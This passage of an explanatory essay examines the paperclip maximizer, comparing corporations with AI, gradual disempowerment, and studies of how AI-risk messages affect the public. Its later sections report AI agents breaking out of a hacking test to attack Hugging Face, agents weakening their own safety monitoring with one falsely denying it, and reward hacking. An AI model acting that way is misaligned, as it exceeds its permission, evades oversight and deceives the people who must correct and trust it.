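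Stross also uses corporations to predict what AI will do, and he expects it to make the old problems worse because software changes faster than the law can. He warns of propaganda aimed at individual voters, faked video, apps that learn how to addict their users, and a game that directs its players to commit mob violence against people it has located by their phones. The game's developer has no political aim and is only trying to make money. Chiang, by contrast, uses the comparison to move attention away from AI. Stross's forecast depends on how closely companies resemble the machines. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on the website Edge, draws a hopeful lesson from the same comparison, describing corporations as "sociopaths" that have nevertheless been a great force for good.

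### How close is the match?

Companies can already outperform any individual at some kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, gives the example of Boeing, whose best airliner is surely far better than anything one engineer could design. Thousands of people can work on parts of an airliner's design at the same time, but strategy is harder to divide. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have hired a very strong Go player, but it would not have played much better than that person. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large team of opponents from around the world.

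A simple model shows how slowly a company's best idea improves as it adds people. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the company always picks the best idea. Ten people thinking independently will produce a best idea of about 131 on average, a hundred people about 150 and a thousand about 165. Growing from a hundred people to a thousand therefore means paying 900 more salaries for a gain of about 15 points. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers don't always recognize the best idea.

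Adding staff helps even less with speed. A large staff can do more work in a day, but when each decision depends on the one before, the company moves no faster than the people making the decisions. Even so, the regulators Stross describes were years late in dealing with companies. An AI could run faster than any human and improve its own algorithms. Companies can do little to improve their employees' brains. Arbital notes that very few have even tried internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future results, perhaps because the bets tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

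The law deters companies from crime by threatening the people who run them. An executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison. If a company had a rival's boss murdered, most of the benefit would go to shareholders, while the people who arranged it would take the risk. Companies also have to deal with governments, competitors and suppliers of similar ability. A paperclip maximizer with a large enough lead would not need to bargain with anybody, although whether any AI could gain such a lead is disputed.

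Companies are also less single-minded than the comparison suggests. Yudkowsky writes that tobacco companies have done terrible things, but that their employees would balk at being turned into paperclips. Company law can make companies more single-minded, however. In *Feeding the Beast* (2021), Dominic Leggett called corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose" and argued that where the law is weak, they may be legally obliged to harm people if shareholders would gain. A company can therefore be far more ruthless than most of its staff and still fall well short of a paperclip maximizer.

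Nearly all these limits exist because companies consist of people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if that changed. They argue that the economy and the state serve human interests fairly well largely because both need humans. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies need people as workers and customers, governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and these people can refuse to cooperate.

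If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and most people would lose power as customers. Governments that taxed AI profits would have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose out to faster competitors, and the winners could use their money to lobby against restrictions. People might stay comfortable but lose control of the economy's direction or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Alexander's *Ascended Economy* (2016) had imagined something similar, with automated companies gathering resources to expand and gather more, like players of a strategy game.

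In this account, no single AI needs a goal like making paperclips. Each could do what its owner asked while the system as a whole stopped serving people. The account therefore fits Stross's talk better than Bostrom's story. It also implies that the differences between companies and AIs are temporary, because a company run by AI could make decisions at machine speed, and its managers would have no fear of prison. It might also have no employees who would refuse an order, unless the developers had trained the AI to refuse.

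Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that this leaves out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organize, and conflict over AI could change its course long before the process was complete. Some history supports him, including the car safety laws that Stross describes. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they answer that companies' growing economic power would also weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. Strikes, boycotts and tax revolts work because someone needs the labour, customers or tax revenue, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the years before AI has replaced most workers.

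## Does the image help or harm public understanding of AI risk?

Unlike Chiang, some critics of the paperclip maximizer worry about superintelligence and object only to the image. They think it makes a serious danger sound ridiculous or explains it wrongly. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on the paperclip story, so the evidence consists of individual readers' reactions, the behaviour of recent AI systems and tests of other messages about AI.

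### Is the story too silly?

In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, Jeff Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2017) complained that people who doubted the danger often asked him for an example, and that he had never seen one he could believe. He listed five. Four were the paperclip maximizer, a machine that calculates pi, a search for a Parkinson's cure that damages the biosphere, and a drug that prevents cancer by killing people before they are old enough to get it. The fifth was Turry, a handwriting robot in an essay by Tim Urban, which wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with stacks of marketing notes. He found them all "kind of silly", though he was fairly sure that nobody had meant the paperclip example to be realistic. Each invites the obvious question of why anyone would build such a thing, or why they wouldn't just stop it, and he found that critics then became much less willing to engage.

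Some people have dismissed the whole subject for this reason. One newcomer to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of its main causes, read about the paperclip maximizer and then the intelligence explosion, decided this was stupid and did not weigh the arguments. The newcomer later reconsidered because of a case built on things most people already accept: computers react faster than we do, remember more and can already out-plan the best humans at chess and Go.

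Defenders reply that the strangeness is useful. The goal is deliberately dull, and one defender compares the story to a Zen koan, which sounds absurd until the listener grasps the point. Someone who asks why a brilliant machine would care about paperclips is already close to the orthogonality thesis. A more believable story might describe a digital assistant that makes its users happy by gradually removing everything else from their minds. But that story is more like familiar films about evil robots and genies, so readers may take the familiar moral from it.

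This defence assumes that people stay puzzled long enough to work out the answer. They are more likely to do so in a conversation, where somebody can answer the obvious questions, than when reading a newspaper headline.

### Does it teach the wrong lesson?

In October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people misunderstood the paperclip example. Someone offered the usual interpretation, in which people ask for paperclips and the AI obeys too literally. Yudkowsky replied that this was exactly the misunderstanding he meant, and that the lesson people drew from it was false and not valuable.

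In the popular version, the danger comes from a careless order, so a more careful one, perhaps with a rule against harming anyone, might remove it. In Yudkowsky's version, the wording of the order makes no difference, because the AI would go on making whatever it happened to value even if its owner asked for only ten paperclips or for something else entirely. A reader who knows only the popular version may think the problem is much easier than Yudkowsky does.

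The popular version still has a valid lesson. A measure that works well in ordinary conditions can fail badly when something powerful tries to maximize it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A school that cares only about exam results, for example, may stop teaching anything that isn't in the exam. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2003 with his argument about tiny smiling mannequins. His later objection is presumably to the assumption that builders could get an AI to adopt the goal they gave it.

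LessWrong's change of name to "squiggle maximizer" removes the suggestion that anybody wanted the product. Some of the site's users objected that the new name merges two ideas. A machine that makes paperclips because people told it to is not a squiggle maximizer, even though both ideas began with the same example. One user asked why tiny molecular shapes were a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else. Another asked whether every AI with inner misalignment would end up like this, or only some of them. One drawback of the new name is that it ties a general warning about training to a much more specific prediction.

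Using paperclips as the one example for two decades probably made public confusion about AI risk worse. Readers who see no other example may conclude that the danger comes from factories, because they have nothing to compare it with to work out the underlying problem.

### Does it still describe real AI?

Unlike the paperclip maximizer, today's language models aren't built around a single goal. They first learn to predict human writing, and they usually understand what a request means. *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?*, an October 2026 essay in Engelsberg Ideas, argues that thought experiments like the paperclip maximizer reveal more about our intuitions and fears than about AI.

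Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains why the old worry has returned. Early language models could answer a single question but not carry out a complex task. Companies wanted models that could, so they added training that rewards success at coding, hacking and games. The essay argues that this gives a model goals at several levels: to succeed at the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that would make it more successful in general.

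The incident in the essay's title became public in July 2026. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The immediate consequences were limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. They were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models.

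*The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer* (Miessler, 2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, called the attack an actual instance of the scenario. *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, by ndurner, is more reassuring. It borrows another commentator's description of the models as "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned", because they used forbidden methods but pursued only the task they had been given. The same is true of the machine in the popular paperclip story, whose owner really did want paperclips. The attack therefore looks more like that version, which Yudkowsky rejects, than like his own, although on a vastly smaller scale.

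ndurner also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who says that reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, does not imply instrumental convergence. That is right as a general point, but the search for better infrastructure that Cotra described suggests some convergence, at least towards resources.

OpenAI disclosed two further cases in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents considered whether to keep safety monitoring in place, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following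 instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Excessive zeal would fit the popular paperclip story, while a tendency to evade monitoring would be closer to inner misalignment. In either case, the agents' good grasp of language did not keep them from exceeding their permission.

Other findings fit the story less well. OpenAI found that its models, unlike a paperclip maximizer, became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said the persistence that let an internal model work on mathematics for long periods also gave it more opportunities to do things that users had not authorized.

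Anthropic researchers have tried to measure how consistent AI failures are. gu-log's *Will AI Fail as a 'Paperclip Maximizer' or a 'Hot Mess'?* (2026) explains that they divided errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is unpredictable. They defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

incoherence = error from variance ÷ total error

The incoherence score is the share of a model's error that comes from variance (random error) rather than bias (consistent error). A machine that made paperclips regardless of what anyone asked for would score 0, and one whose mistakes were completely random would score 1. In every task and model the researchers tested, the score rose as the models reasoned for longer. This is evidence against expecting long-running AIs to fail like paperclip maximizers. But the score can rise even if bias doesn't fall. If bias stays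 at 2 units and variance rises from 2 units to 6, incoherence goes from 0.5 to 0.75. Hundreds of agents breaking out of containment also don't look much like random error, although those agents could learn from one another's messages.

The paperclip maximizer is out of date as a description of how AI works, but its warning about machines that pursue a task too far is more relevant than it was in 2003. The July attack gives people the kind of example that jefftk could not find in 2017, and understanding it doesn't require them to imagine a company foolish enough to build a paperclip machine.

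### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Chiang did not think technology companies were spreading fear of AI as a distraction, but such fear could distract people whatever its source. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends serious discussion of existential risk, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about that risk unconstructive and asked for action on actual risks. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar makes the milder criticism that thought experiments like Bostrom's make it very easy to talk about a future AI disaster, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

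*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the results.

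Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. If reading about extinction distracted people from present harms, those who had read about it would give present harms lower ratings. The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines, with p-values corrected for the number of tests in the last column. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

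| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
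| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 before adjustment, 0.71 after |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. If anything, the headlines made people slightly more worried about present harms too. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

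The experiments are good evidence that worrying about extinction does not make people worry less about other things. They are weaker evidence about newspapers, research funding and parliaments, where space, money and time are limited. They also measured opinions right after a short reading, while critics are concerned about years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

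Both researchers are political scientists at Zurich, and neither seems to have had a stake in showing that talk of extinction is harmless. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced their paper, so any bias she had was probably toward finding such talk harmful.

### Which messages move people?

A message can leave people's other worries intact and still fail to move them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling from each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children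 also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

The method ranks messages against one another, so a message could persuade many people and still come last. It also records what people say would move them, which may differ from what they later do. With only three messages per theme, one badly received message pulled down the whole mental health theme. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst across all demographic groups, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

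Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor result. People avoid reminders of death, find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. This last error, exponential growth bias, affects even educated people who know about it, and it makes a rapid takeover by a self-improving AI feel unrealistic. That would be a problem for the paperclip story too, and Lantz hoped his game would correct this intuition. However, the explanations come from earlier psychological research, and the message test did not measure any of them.

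The paper is not neutral, since it comes from people who want to mobilize the public in favour of AI regulation. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, whose surveys the paper relies on, and the others work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. But they also say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the result goes against their own experience.

A longer argument may do better than a short message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin for about 35 and then took questions. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched, the median estimate of the chance that AI would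 cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median could move only in large steps. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most; nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

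These people had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their starting estimate was already ten times the 5 per cent median AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Both authors took part in the event they were evaluating. Soares is also president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and was promoting his book.

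In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), who have less at stake, mainly tested whether people's opinions of AI change when a text describes it in human terms, for example by saying that a model thinks or decides. Among 718 participants, this wording made little or no difference to immediate opinions. This gives some reason to doubt that the paperclip story misleads people merely by describing what a machine "wants", although the texts were explanatory articles about language models and recommendation systems rather than stories.

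To check that reading could change opinions, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards, the 97 people in the analysis had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, was about 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the paperclip story.

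The Doomsday group had no control group of its own, and the researchers measured its opinions only immediately before and after the reading. The questions about safety testing and loss of control differed between the two surveys, which could account for part of any change in the answers. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so that result is more reliable. It shows that alarming material can make people think worse of AI within an hour, but it doesn't show that the material helps them understand how an AI might become dangerous.
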